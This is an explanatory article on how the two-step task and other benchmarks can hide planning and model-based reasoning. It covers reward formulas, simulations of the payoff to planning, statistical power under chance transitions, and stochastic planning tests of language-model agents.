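# Whether benchmark designs hide planning and model-based reasoning in language-model agents

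## Planning, model-based choice and the two-step task

Planning means choosing an action by working out beforehand what is likely to follow from it. Psychologists study it in people and animals, and computer scientists build it into programs that play chess or steer robots. Large language models now carry out tasks on their own, and researchers ask whether these models plan too. They mostly test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A score measures how well a task went, not how the model chose its actions. An agent that plans well may score no better than one that never plans, perhaps because planning doesn't improve results on the task or because the results depend mostly on luck.

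A language model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a second program runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and reports the result, and the model proposes the next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for graduate students, calls this second program the harness. The harness writes the prompts (the text the model receives), calls outside tools and tracks the task's progress. An agent that books a train ticket, for example, might read a timetable, pick a connection, find it sold out and try another date. Each step changes which steps are possible next, so looking ahead could help.

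### States, actions, transitions and rewards

Suppose a commuter who wants fresh bread is standing at a bus stop. Her current situation is her state. She has two actions, boarding bus 1 to the market or bus 2 to the harbour. The move from one state to the next after an action is a transition. Each place has a baker who may or may not have bread left, and the bread is the reward. If bus 1 always reaches the market, the transition is deterministic. If roadworks sometimes send it to the harbour, the transition is stochastic, meaning that it depends partly on chance. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) give the standard name for a problem in this form, a Markov decision process, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of the psychological research. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each transition after each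 action, and the rewards.

The commuter could learn in a model-free way, by repeating actions that brought reward before, without using knowledge of where they lead. If she boards bus 1 and finds bread, she boards bus 1 more often from then on. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes this strategy as an elaborated form of the law of effect, Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat what brought them reward. Model-based planning means choosing an action by using knowledge of where actions lead to predict their likely consequences. The "model" in both names refers to this knowledge and is unrelated to the "model" in "language model". If a neighbour mentions that the harbour baker has bread today, a planner boards bus 2 even if she has never found bread that way. A model-free learner cannot use the tip, because it is about a place and she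 keeps track only of buses.

Planning adapts immediately to new information of this kind, but it takes effort. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that N decisions in a row with K options each give K^N possible sequences to consider, so ten decisions with two options each give 1,024. Model-free learning needs only a stored value for each action. Kool and colleagues argue that it can therefore be rational not to plan when planning would add little reward. An agent that does not plan on a given task may thus still be able to plan.

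Suppose roadworks divert bus 1 to the harbour one morning, and the commuter finds bread there. A model-free learner boards bus 1 again the next day because that trip led to bread. A planner who expects the road to be clear boards bus 2, which usually goes to the harbour. The two-step task is an experimental version of this situation.

### One trial of the original two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people choose between Tibetan characters in coloured boxes, over 201 trials each, while in a brain scanner. Later researchers kept the task's structure but presented it as a story about space travel. Kool and colleagues gave the story version to people online, and Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave a similar version as plain text to GPT-3, an early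 OpenAI language model.

In the story version, the participant starts each trial by picking one of two spaceships, A or B. Ship A flies to the red planet on 70% of trips and to the purple planet on 30%. Ship B has the opposite odds, and these odds never change. Each planet has two aliens, and the participant picks one, who hands over either treasure or nothing.

Each of the four aliens has its own drifting chance of giving treasure. After every trial, the computer adds a random number to that chance (drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.025) and turns it back whenever it would pass 0.25 or 0.75. Over 50 trials, these changes typically add up to about 0.18, roughly a third of the whole range, so the best alien at one point may be a poor choice later, and participants have to keep learning until the end. Daw and colleagues told their participants in advance that the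 chances of reward would change and the first-stage odds would not. They also told them that each first choice mainly led to one of the two second-stage situations, without revealing which, and then gave everyone 50 practice trials.

Researchers call the 70% flights common transitions and the 30% flights rare transitions. If a participant boards ship A, makes a rare transition to the purple planet, and receives treasure from an alien there, which ship should she take next?

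When a rare flight on ship A to the purple planet ends in treasure, a model-free learner takes ship A again because that choice was rewarded. A planner attributes the treasure to an alien on the purple planet and switches to ship B, which is more likely to go there. If ship A makes its common flight to the red planet and finds treasure, both learners board it again, and an observer learns almost nothing about which strategy is in use. Rare flights also distinguish the strategies when there is no treasure. After an empty-handed trip to the purple planet on ship A, a model-free learner becomes less likely to choose ship A, while a planner has a reason to stay with it because it usually goes to the red planet.

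This yields a choice signature, a pattern in successive choices that should differ between planners and non-planners. An observer counts how often people choose the same ship again, separately for trips with and without treasure and for common and rare flights. Treasure makes a model-free learner more likely to repeat its choice after either kind of flight. It makes a planner more likely to repeat the choice after a common flight but less likely after a rare one, a pattern called an interaction between reward and transition. Daw and colleagues found both effects. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice overall, and there was also an interaction that would arise by chance less than 1 time in 10,000. Of the 17 participants, 14 individually showed the effect of reward, 10 showed the interaction, and 7 showed both. People also tended to repeat their previous choice regardless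 of its outcome.

### The formulas and the planning weight

The same logic can be written as a short computer program, which lets researchers put a number on the mixture. Let Q stand for a learner's estimate of how much reward an action will bring, with treasure worth 1 and nothing worth 0. After each trial the learner corrects its estimate for the alien it chose:

new Q(alien) = Q(alien) + α × [reward − Q(alien)]

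The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the actual outcome and the one the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the surprise that goes into the new estimate.

The model-free value of the ship changes in two steps, which Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, write out separately and which combine into one line:

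new Q_MF(ship) = Q_MF(ship) + α × [Q(alien) − Q_MF(ship)] + α × λ × [reward − Q(alien)]

Here Q(alien) is the estimate from before the reward arrived. The ship's value first moves towards the value of the alien that the trip led to, and then a fraction λ of the final surprise passes back to the ship. When λ is 1, the two Q(alien) terms cancel and the ship's value moves straight towards the reward. When λ is 0, the reward does not change the ship's value on the current trip and can affect it only on later trips, through the alien's improved estimate. The learner is model-free because this formula does not use the flight odds.

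A planner uses the odds directly. It takes the best alien on each planet and weights each by the chance of arriving there:

Q_MB(ship A) = 0.7 × [best Q(alien) on red] + 0.3 × [best Q(alien) on purple]

For ship B, the weights 0.7 and 0.3 are swapped. The planner recalculates this sum before every choice. It also needs an estimate of which ship flies more often to which planet. In Lei and Solway's version, it counts the past flights that fit each of the two possible assignments of ships to planets and uses the assignment with the higher count. Both strategies use the same estimates for the aliens, so they can differ only in their choice of ship, and planning in this task therefore means looking one move ahead.

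Daw and colleagues let both calculations run side by side and blended their results:

Q_net(ship) = w × Q_MB(ship) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(ship)

The planning weight w runs from 0, purely model-free, to 1, purely model-based. A last formula, the softmax rule, turns the blended values into a probability of choice:

P(ship A) = exp[β × Q_net(ship A)] / (exp[β × Q_net(ship A)] + exp[β × Q_net(ship B)])

Here, exp is the exponential function and β sets how closely choices follow the values. At β = 0 the learner picks a ship at random, and when β is large it picks the higher-valued ship almost every time.

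Some numbers show how the parts fit together. Let α and λ be 0.5 and β be 5, settings that Kool and colleagues used in simulations because they lie close to typical estimates for people. Both ships start with a model-free value of 0.5, and each planet has one alien at 0.5 and one at 0.25. The learner boards ship A, makes the rare flight to the purple planet, picks the better alien and receives treasure. That alien's value rises to 0.75. The model-free value of ship A rises to 0.625, and ship B stays at 0.5. The planner's sums come to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 for ship A and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675 for ship B. One strategy now prefers ship A and the other prefers ship B. The same arithmetic for all four possible outcomes gives these chances of boarding ship A again:

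| Outcome of the trip on ship A | Model-free learner (w = 0) | Planner (w = 1) | Mixture (w = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common flight, treasure | 65% | 62% | 64% |
| Rare flight, treasure | 65% | 38% | 55% |
| Common flight, nothing | 35% | 38% | 36% |
| Rare flight, nothing | 35% | 62% | 45% |

The mixture's weight of 0.39 is the median that Daw and colleagues estimated for their participants. After a rare flight with treasure, such a learner still boards the same ship more often than not, so someone who watched only those trials would call it model-free. With these settings, it would switch ships more often than stay only if w exceeded about 0.56. Its planning shows up in the gap between 64% and 55%, but with only a few dozen trials, random choices can easily hide a gap of nine percentage points.

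Researchers estimate w by finding the parameter values that make a participant's choices most probable. The middle half of Daw and colleagues' participants had estimates between 0.29 and 0.59. Kool and colleagues analysed 197 people who did the original task online and found a lower median of 0.27, with the middle half between 0 and 0.66. Their data also show that a single experiment can leave the mixture poorly determined. Two standard criteria for comparing formulas of different complexity gave different results, one favouring the blend and the other the purely model-free account. They kept the blend mainly for consistency with earlier work.

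The weight w gives the share of planning in a learner's choices and does not measure skill. A learner with w = 1 and a small β plans on every trial but still chooses erratically. A high w does not necessarily bring in more treasure either. Kool and colleagues showed that planning earns almost nothing extra in the original task.

The blend itself is an assumption. Lei and Solway tested it on four data sets and found that planning influenced choices less when the two strategies' values were further apart, so one fixed w per person is better understood as an average. Kuperwajs and colleagues report a deeper dispute about the signature. Some researchers argue that sophisticated model-free learning can imitate planning, and others that planners with a mistaken idea of the task can look model-free. Researchers still use the task. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models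 with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as the test case for planning, with a simplified version of the blended formula as a baseline.

### Competence and performance

Kuperwajs and colleagues call planning inherently unobservable, so researchers infer it from choices. Language models offer a way round this in principle, because researchers can examine their internal workings. But for agents that act in an environment, van Duijn and colleagues list no internal evidence about whether the agent represents its surroundings, and only sparse behavioural evidence. Judgements about planning in agents therefore rest largely on what the agents do in tests.

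Chomsky (1965) addressed the same difficulty in linguistics by separating competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows that the past tense is "swam". In planning, competence is what an agent can do, and performance is what it does on a given test.

Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to the study of machines, using two cases from developmental and animal psychology. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Poor control of their hands could explain this equally well, so researchers instead measured how long infants looked at puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The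 infants stared longer at the floating objects, apparently because they had expected them to fall. In the second case, chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract might be the only obstacle. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Since he failed even when he didn't need to speak, a real lack of ability became the more likely explanation.

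Some obstacles to demonstrating an ability are specific to language models. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model without conversational training that cannot answer in the format a test requires, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability being tested. They also note that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while models start without them. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites similar work by Hu and Frank, who found that a task's auxiliary demands can mask a model's abilities. Testing a bare model can also miss what the whole agent can do. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi but played reasonably once a harness added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

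The distinction can be abused, because anyone attached to the idea that a system plans can explain away each failure by pointing to some hidden competence, and then no result would ever count against the claim. Nim's case suggests that whoever suspects a hidden ability should name the obstacle, remove it, and accept the result if the ability still fails to appear. Successes also need careful interpretation, because an agent can pass a test of planning without planning, for instance by recalling a solution from its training text.

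Whether a test can miss planning is a separate question from whether tests of language models have missed it. Researchers can study the first question with simple programs whose strategies they wrote themselves, because they know whether each program plans and can see whether its score reflects that. Finding a flaw in a task's design is not enough to answer the second, because a flawed test may still have given the right result for a model that does not plan.

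There is some reason to think that benchmark designs may hide planning. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue that language models learn to plan whole sequences during training, yet often appear short-sighted in use. When models generated random sequences in one experiment, their planning was limited when they worked from a human-written prompt and grew stronger as their own output accumulated. A test that looked only at the first few choices would have underestimated their ability to plan. However, the experiment covered only sequence generation, so tests of agents that act in an environment need to be examined separately.

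## Tasks in which planning earns no extra reward

An agent's score can reveal its planning only if planning raises the score. When Kool, Cushman and Gershman simulated planners and model-free learners in the original two-step task for their 2016 paper, the planners collected hardly any more treasure. Researchers had long assumed that planning raised the score in this task, and some had called it the optimal strategy, as the same three researchers recall in their 2018 review chapter, *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. The assumption seems plausible because a planner knows everything that a model-free learner knows and also where the ships usually go.

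### Computing the payoff to planning

The payoff to planning is the extra reward that a planning agent earns over the same agent without planning. In terms of the planning weight w:

payoff to planning = average reward per trial at w = 1 − average reward per trial at w = 0

The planner and the non-planner being compared must have the same learning rate α and consistency of choice β. Otherwise the non-planner could choose consistently while the planner chooses erratically, and the difference in their rewards would have little to do with planning.

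Kool and colleagues used simulated agents that followed the blended formula, because nobody can switch off a person's planning while leaving everything else about the person unchanged. They generated drifting reward chances for the four aliens over 201 trials, then had agents with eleven values of w, from 0 to 1, do the task with those same chances, so that no agent had an easier set of aliens. To measure how much reward rose or fell as w increased, they fitted a straight line to the eleven results (a linear regression). They did this for many combinations of learning rate and choice randomness, repeated everything with 1,000 fresh sets of reward chances, and averaged the slopes.

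The slopes were close to zero for every combination. Learners earned about the same whether or not they planned, regardless of how fast they learned or how consistently they chose. λ, which controls how much of the final surprise passes back to the ship, also made little difference. Akam, Costa and Dayan had reached the same conclusion a year earlier by giving each strategy its own best settings.

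Two later variants of the task had the same problem. In Dezfouli and Balleine's variant, each alien gives treasure with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2, and on every trial there is a 20% chance that the computer picks again between these two values. The slopes were again flat. Doll and colleagues removed the rare flights. Their participants start each trial in one of two first-stage states, and each choice always leads to one particular second-stage state. Planning earned slightly more in this version if an agent learned slowly and chose very consistently, but the learning rates and choice consistency estimated for human participants were outside that range. Reliable transitions alone were therefore not enough to make planning worthwhile.

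### Why planning earned so little

Planning affects only the choice of ship, and several features of the original task keep that choice from making much difference to the reward.

One reason planning earns no extra reward is that the aliens' reward chances span a narrow range, from 0.25 to 0.75. Two numbers picked at random from a range differ on average by a third of its width, so two aliens' chances typically differ by only about 0.17. Letting the chances run from 0 to 1 doubles this difference to 0.33. When Kool and colleagues made only that change, planning earned slightly more reward, mainly for agents that learned slowly and chose consistently.

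The second choice on each trial shrinks the difference further. If the market and the harbour in the earlier example each had ten bakers instead of one, the commuter would almost certainly find bread at either place, so it would hardly matter which bus she took. Having two aliens per planet has a milder effect of the same kind, because a planet is only as good as its best alien and both planets often have a fairly good one. In 10,000 simulated sets of reward chances ranging from 0 to 1, the two planets' best aliens differed by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.33 when each planet had one alien.

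In the original task's narrower range, the difference of 0.27 between the planets falls to about 0.13. An agent that boards ships at random reaches the better planet half the time, so it collects only about 0.07 fewer treasures per trip than an agent that always knows which planet is better and always gets there. A model-free learner does better than random because it keeps boarding ships that have recently led to treasure. Even under these ideal conditions, the advantage of planning over model-free learning would therefore be less than 0.07 treasures per trip.

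The slow drift of the reward chances also helps the model-free learner, which has to find out by experience which ship is now better. In the original task, an alien's chance of giving treasure typically changes by only about 0.08 over ten trials, which gives the learner plenty of time. Kool and colleagues tried seven drift rates from 0 to 0.5, measured as the typical change per trial; the original rate is 0.025. Planning earned the most extra reward at a drift rate of 0.1 when the reward chances had the original narrow range, and at 0.2 when they ran from 0 to 1. At much higher rates the extra reward fell again, presumably because a planner can then predict little from an alien's last result.

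The other two features directly involve chance. Rare flights take planners to planets they did not choose, and a single outcome of treasure or nothing is weak evidence of how likely an alien currently is to give treasure.

To find out which of the five features mattered most, Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations of the original and improved settings. For each combination, they averaged the effect of planning on reward across the different kinds of agent. No single improvement changed the effect much. The effect in the original task was only 1.3 standard deviations from the effects in the five tasks with one improvement, and it was slightly larger than the smallest of them. With all five improvements, the effect was about 230 times as large as in the original task and 5.7 standard deviations above the largest effect in any task with four improvements.

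The figure of 230 is large because the original effect was almost zero. The jump from four improvements to five is more informative, because it suggests that the features limit one another. A reliable ship helps little if both planets are about equally good, and a large difference between the planets helps little if the agent cannot tell which one is better. A designer who corrects one obvious flaw in a task may therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the flaw was harmless.

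### The redesigned task

The redesigned two-step task combines all five changes. It keeps the story of spaceships and aliens, but each trial starts at random in one of two states. Each state has its own pair of ships, and in both pairs, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other always flies to the purple planet.

| Feature | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | One, with one pair of ships | Two, each with its own pair of ships |
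| Flights | 70% to one planet, 30% to the other | Always to the same planet |
| Aliens on each planet | Two | One |
| Reward for a trip | Treasure or nothing | The alien's current value, from −4 to +5 points |
| Typical drift per trial | 5% of the range of reward chances | 22% of the range of points |

Without rare flights, researchers need another way to distinguish planners from model-free learners, and the second pair of ships provides it. Call the first pair A and B and the second pair C and D. Ships A and C fly to the red planet, B and D to the purple one. A planner no longer has to weigh two destinations, so its formula shrinks to a single term:

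Q_MB(ship) = Q(alien at the ship's destination)

Suppose both learners value the red alien and its two ships at 1 point, and the purple alien and its ships at 1.5. One trip on ship A then brings 5 points. With α and λ at 0.5, as before, the estimate for the red alien rises to 3 and the model-free value of ship A rises to 2. If the next trial offers ships A and B again, both learners prefer A. If it offers C and D, the planner prefers C, which it now values at 3 points because C flies to the same alien as A. The model-free learner has had no new experience with C, so it still values C at 1 point and prefers D. Planning therefore makes a difference mainly when the starting state changes from one trial to the next.

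Patzelt, Kool and colleagues acknowledge in *Incentives Boost Model-Based Control Across a Range of Severity* that one might call the task "degenerate" as a test of sequential decisions, since it has a single choice with a guaranteed result. A high w in this task shows that someone can apply what they learn about a destination to another route that leads there, but not that they can think several moves ahead.

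Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online to compare the two tasks. After training, 207 did 125 trials of the original task and 199 did 125 trials of the redesigned one. The researchers excluded people who responded too slowly on more than a fifth of the trials, which left 197 and 184. They estimated w for each person and compared it with that person's reward, after subtracting what random choices would have earned on average from the same aliens.

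| Result | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Median w | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation of w with reward | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Predicted reward per trial at w = 0 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted gain per trial from full planning | 0.002 | 0.67 |

The correlation in the original task was not statistically significant. With 197 people, the true relation could still be weakly positive, but not as strong as in the redesigned task. The estimates of w are also imprecise. When the researchers simulated 200 agents with known settings, the estimated and true values of w correlated at 0.68. Such errors usually weaken a correlation, so 0.55 may understate the relation between planning and reward.

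Kool and colleagues express the predicted gains as increases of 0.42% and 215%. The second figure should be about 115%, because a rise from 0.58 to 1.25 points takes the reward to 215% of its starting value. Even the corrected percentage depends on where the scale starts. Gains and losses nearly cancel out on a scale from −4 to +5, so the reward without planning is close to zero and any improvement looks large beside it. If the aliens had given between 0 and 9 points instead, the same gain of 0.67 points would have been an increase of about 15%.

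It is fairer to compare the tasks in money, because participants received one cent per point in the original task and one cent per two points in the redesigned one. Over 125 trials, full planning would have earned a participant an extra quarter of a cent in the original task and about 42 cents in the redesigned one. These predictions come from comparing different people, and those who plan more may also be more attentive. The simulations avoid this problem because their agents differed only in w, and they show the same pattern.

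### Whether people planned more because it paid

The higher median w in the redesigned task could mean that people noticed that planning earned more reward and planned more. If so, any test of planning that lacks this reward would hide planning in two ways, because participants would plan less and their scores would not reflect the planning they did.

But the two tasks differ in much more than their payoff. Kool and colleagues themselves suggest an alternative explanation, that certain features, such as reliable flights or the threat of losing points, might prompt people to plan automatically, whether or not planning earns more.

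Effort could also account for the difference. In the original task, a planner has to weigh two planets with two aliens each. In the redesigned task, it only has to remember where a ship goes and what reward the alien there last gave, so planning takes less effort as well as earning more. Effort does seem to affect how much people plan. Kool, Gershman and Cushman, in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, mixed trials that required one choice with trials that required two in a row, and kept the available rewards the same. People planned less when they had to look further ahead. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, however, people tended to plan more as the task became more complex, and fell back on model-free choice only when complexity and uncertainty were both high. The original two-step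 task has more choices and less predictable flights than the redesigned one, so this finding could also explain why people planned less in the original.

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), a follow-up by the same three researchers, varied the stakes within each task. At the start of every trial, a cue showed participants whether the reward would count once or five times. If large rewards simply prompt people to plan, w should rise on high-stakes trials in both tasks. If people weigh how much reward planning would add, w should rise only in the redesigned task, because planning adds almost nothing in the original task even when the reward is multiplied by five.

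The median w rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes in the redesigned task, but showed no statistically significant change in the original task. Participants did notice the cues in the original task, because their choices became more consistent at high stakes in both tasks, by about the same amount. The result for the redesigned task held in two larger groups. Patzelt and colleagues found more planning at high stakes among 839 people online, and *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* reports the same for 205 mostly female young adults, who also performed better on high-stakes trials.

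This is evidence against the idea that large rewards automatically make people plan harder. It is not conclusive, because each ship still had a fixed destination in one task but not in the other. People might have been willing to plan harder in both tasks but able to do so only in the one with fixed destinations.

Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, avoided this problem by varying how much planning increased reward within a single task. They used a version of the redesigned task in which aliens gave 0 to 9 points. For the first 125 trials, one group of psychology students saw a different pair of ships from the previous trial on 80% of trials. The other group saw the same pair again on 80% of trials. Planning helps mainly when the pair changes, so it should have earned more extra reward in the first group. Simulations with 500 agents per condition confirmed this, although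 the effect was small. The correlation between w and total reward was 0.168 with frequent changes and 0.036 with frequent repetitions.

Both groups then did another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time. The researchers estimated w from this second phase only, when the task was identical for everyone. Among the 140 students in the analysis, those who had seen frequent changes had a mean w of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for those who had seen frequent repetitions. The flights were equally reliable in both groups and neither group could lose points, so the rival explanation from 2016 cannot explain this difference.

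The evidence for more planning comes only from the fitted values of w. Held and colleagues had also predicted that the groups would differ in how often they returned to a planet after a good or bad result, but found no such difference. It is also unclear what the students had learned. A correlation of 0.168 means that w accounted for about 3% of the variation in the simulated agents' rewards, which would be hard to notice in 125 trials. The students also received no money for their points.

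Practice is another possible reason. Students who met frequent changes had to apply what they learned from one pair of ships to the other four times as often, and they may have become used to doing so. Held and colleagues suggest that frequent changes may also have kept habits from forming, and this group did show less tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward. An experiment could separate the effects of practice and extra reward by giving two groups equally frequent changes and letting planning earn extra reward in only one of them.

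Together, the experiments make it likely that people plan more when planning is worth more. They don't show whether people work out the value of planning from their rewards or respond to something that usually accompanies a higher payoff.

### Why the original task still distinguishes people

The original task remains useful because a record of an agent's choices can help identify whether it plans, even when its reward can't. In simulations by Kool and colleagues, pure planners and pure model-free learners earned the same reward but made clearly different patterns of choices.

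Estimates of planning in the original task also vary in ways that make sense with age, cognitive control and available memory. In their 2018 review, Kool and colleagues describe work by Decker and others in which children showed almost no planning and its influence grew through adolescence. People who did better on tests of cognitive control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, planned more. Planning almost disappeared on trials where participants also had to keep numbers in mind. These patterns would be hard to explain if w were only noise.

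Kool and colleagues suggest that people may plan even when it brings no extra reward because they expect planning to help, as it usually does in everyday life. The long training on where the ships fly may also lead participants to think that they ought to use this knowledge. In either case, w reflects a habit of mind that they had before the experiment or picked up from its instructions. Studies of individual differences need to measure this habit, and a strong incentive might obscure it by pushing everyone towards planning.

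The lack of extra reward may also explain why studies up to 2016 had more often reduced planning than increased it. People can easily give up effort that earns them nothing extra, and they have no reason to put in more. Stress, distraction and long experience with the task all reduced planning. Kool and colleagues knew of only one study that had increased it, using a drug that acts on the brain's dopamine system.

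Someone who plans little in the original task may therefore be unable to plan or may not bother. Patzelt and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by measuring the same people at low and high stakes in the redesigned task and giving them psychiatric questionnaires. At low stakes, people who scored high on sensation seeking planned less than others. At high stakes this difference disappeared, so these people were evidently able to plan but hadn't when the stakes were low. A combined measure of anxiety and depression showed the same pattern.

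Gillan and colleagues had linked compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts to less planning in the original task. Patzelt and colleagues found the same link in the redesigned task, at both low and high stakes. Weak incentives therefore probably don't fully explain why people with these symptoms planned less, although the experiment could not show whether they planned poorly or misjudged when planning was worth the effort.

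## How chance transitions and noisy rewards hide good planning

Planning can raise an agent's expected reward without visibly raising its score. An agent may choose the right ship but land on the wrong planet, or reach the right planet and find no reward on that trip. Chance reduces the advantage of a good choice over a bad one, and it also makes the results noisier, so the remaining difference is harder to detect.

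### How rare flights shrink the difference between two choices

Let V_red and V_purple stand for the average reward of a trip that ends on each planet. Ship A reaches the red planet with probability p and the purple planet otherwise, and ship B has the opposite odds. The two ships are then worth:

value of ship A = p × V_red + (1 − p) × V_purple

value of ship B = (1 − p) × V_red + p × V_purple

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the difference between the choices:

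value of ship A − value of ship B = (2p − 1) × (V_red − V_purple)

When each ship always reaches its usual planet (p = 1), the ships differ in value by as much as the planets do. At p = 0.5, both ships are equally likely to reach either planet, so even a planner who knows everything about the planets gains nothing by choosing carefully. The original two-step task uses p = 0.7, which leaves 40% of the difference. For example, if the red planet is worth 0.6 treasures per trip and the purple planet 0.4, the gap between the ships is 0.20 at p = 1. At p = 0.7, ship A is worth 0.54 and ship B 0.46, so the gap is 0.08. Running more trials does not bring the gap back to 0.20, because the unreliable flights reduce what the planner actually earns.

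### How many trials it takes to see the difference

A reward of treasure or nothing, at close to even odds, has a variance of about 0.25. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.5 treasures per trip, several times the gap between the ships. Suppose one agent always picks the better ship and another picks at random. The random agent averages 0.50 treasures per trip. The better agent averages 0.60 with reliable flights and 0.54 at p = 0.7, so its advantage d is 0.10 or 0.04. A standard formula gives the number of trials each agent needs:

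n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes independent trials and gives about 390 per agent with reliable flights and about 2,450 at p = 0.7. The number rises by a factor of 1/(2p − 1)², here 6.25, because the formula divides by d². Rare flights make the test harder by shrinking the advantage. They hardly change the variance, since a trip still ends in treasure or nothing at nearly even odds.

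Many evaluations use far fewer trials. With 20 per agent, the test would detect the better agent about 10% of the time with reliable flights and 6% of the time at p = 0.7, which is barely above its false-positive rate when the agents are equal. The random agent would collect at least as much treasure as the better one in about a third of such comparisons with reliable flights, and in nearly half at p = 0.7. For 20 trials to be enough, the better agent's advantage would have to be about 0.44 treasures per trip.

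A model-free learner does better than an agent that picks at random, so distinguishing it from a planner takes even more trials. Kool and colleagues estimated that full planning in the original task gains 0.002 treasures per trial. Detecting that gain would take nearly a million trials per agent, or the combined trials of about 7,800 participants in each group. When the researchers subtracted the average reward that each person's aliens gave, the estimate rose to 0.01, which would still take about 39,000 trials per agent to detect.

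### Simulations that separate the two kinds of chance

Removing rare flights from the two-step task usually means adding a second pair of ships, which might itself make planning more worthwhile. Kool and colleagues therefore simulated the task using two pairs of ships, with and without rare flights, and kept the aliens' reward chances the same. With rare flights, planning raised reward much less, and only about as much as in a comparable task with one pair of ships, so the larger benefit of planning had come from the reliable flights.

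To study noisy rewards, Kool and colleagues reduced the task to a repeated choice between two options with drifting values. A value of 0.74 meant a 74% chance of a reward in one version and exactly 0.74 points in the other. Agents that received points chose the better option more often at almost every setting, and their estimates followed the true values more closely. Kool and colleagues then replaced treasure-or-nothing rewards with points in the task with reliable flights and one alien per planet, and the relation between planning and reward became markedly stronger. Noisy rewards therefore lead planners to make worse choices, as well as making planning harder for researchers to detect. A planner may know exactly where each ship goes and still choose badly because it has misjudged the planets. The size of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks, since the points came last in a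 series of five changes that reinforce one another.

### Reasons to keep chance in a test

In the original task, planners and model-free learners respond alike to common transitions, so only rare ones can distinguish their choices. The redesigned task makes the score more informative about planning but the pattern of choices less informative. Kool and colleagues found that simple counts of repeated choices no longer separated a pure model-free learner from one that partly planned, so they had to rely on the fitted planning weight.

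Acting well under uncertainty is also a planning skill. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent can buy stock A, which always earns 0.9, or stock B, which has a 60% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 0.6. The paper tests RAP, a method in which a language model predicts the results of actions and a search program compares possible sequences. RAP generates each prediction several times and keeps the most frequent answer, so it treats stock B as certain to earn 1 and chooses it. RAP works out consequences but discards their probabilities, a fault that a test without chance could not expose. Telling the model to consider uncertainty did not correct it.

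Deng and colleagues designed their own method, PlanU, to keep a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single prediction. Its standard form gives priority to actions with a high average return and adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learned a value of 0.6 for stock B and chose stock A.

Adding chance to a task does not guarantee that it tests planning under uncertainty. At the first international competition for probabilistic planning, in 2004, the winning program ignored probabilities. It planned as if every action had one certain result and made a new plan whenever something unexpected happened. This worked well because many of the problems were ordinary planning problems with some noise added. Probabilities matter more when a mishap is hard to undo, such as when an agent falls into a hole and the game ends.

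### Language-model agents when actions can fail

Deng and colleagues also modified Blocksworld, a task in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks, so that each action had a 20% chance of failing and leaving the blocks where they were. Several planning methods for language models succeeded much less often in this version than in the deterministic one.

Such a drop can occur even if the plans are perfect. If a task needs at least six actions, an agent that follows a six-step plan without retrying failed actions succeeds only if all six work, which has a probability of 0.8⁶, or 26%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved 22% of the six-step tasks when it reasoned step by step without a search program. That score alone doesn't show whether its plans were poor or whether it failed to retry actions that hadn't worked.

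With GPT-4.1 as the model for both, RAP solved 34% of the six-step tasks and PlanU solved 65%. Testing GPT-4.1 only with step-by-step reasoning would have missed much of what it can contribute to a planning agent. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handling uncertainty, because PlanU's search tries out actions in the environment, which gives it experience that an agent with a single attempt lacks.

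In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal while avoiding holes. The ice can be set to be slippery, so that a move goes in the chosen direction a third of the time and to each side a third of the time. An agent that chooses "up" may land above, to the left or to the right, and one that chooses "left" may land to the left, above or below. Two of the three landing places are the same, so the values of the two moves differ by only a third of the difference in value between the tile on the right and the tile below. As with the ships, chance makes the choices more alike. It also changes which move is best, because an agent beside a hole may do well to push against a wall until it slips in a safe direction.

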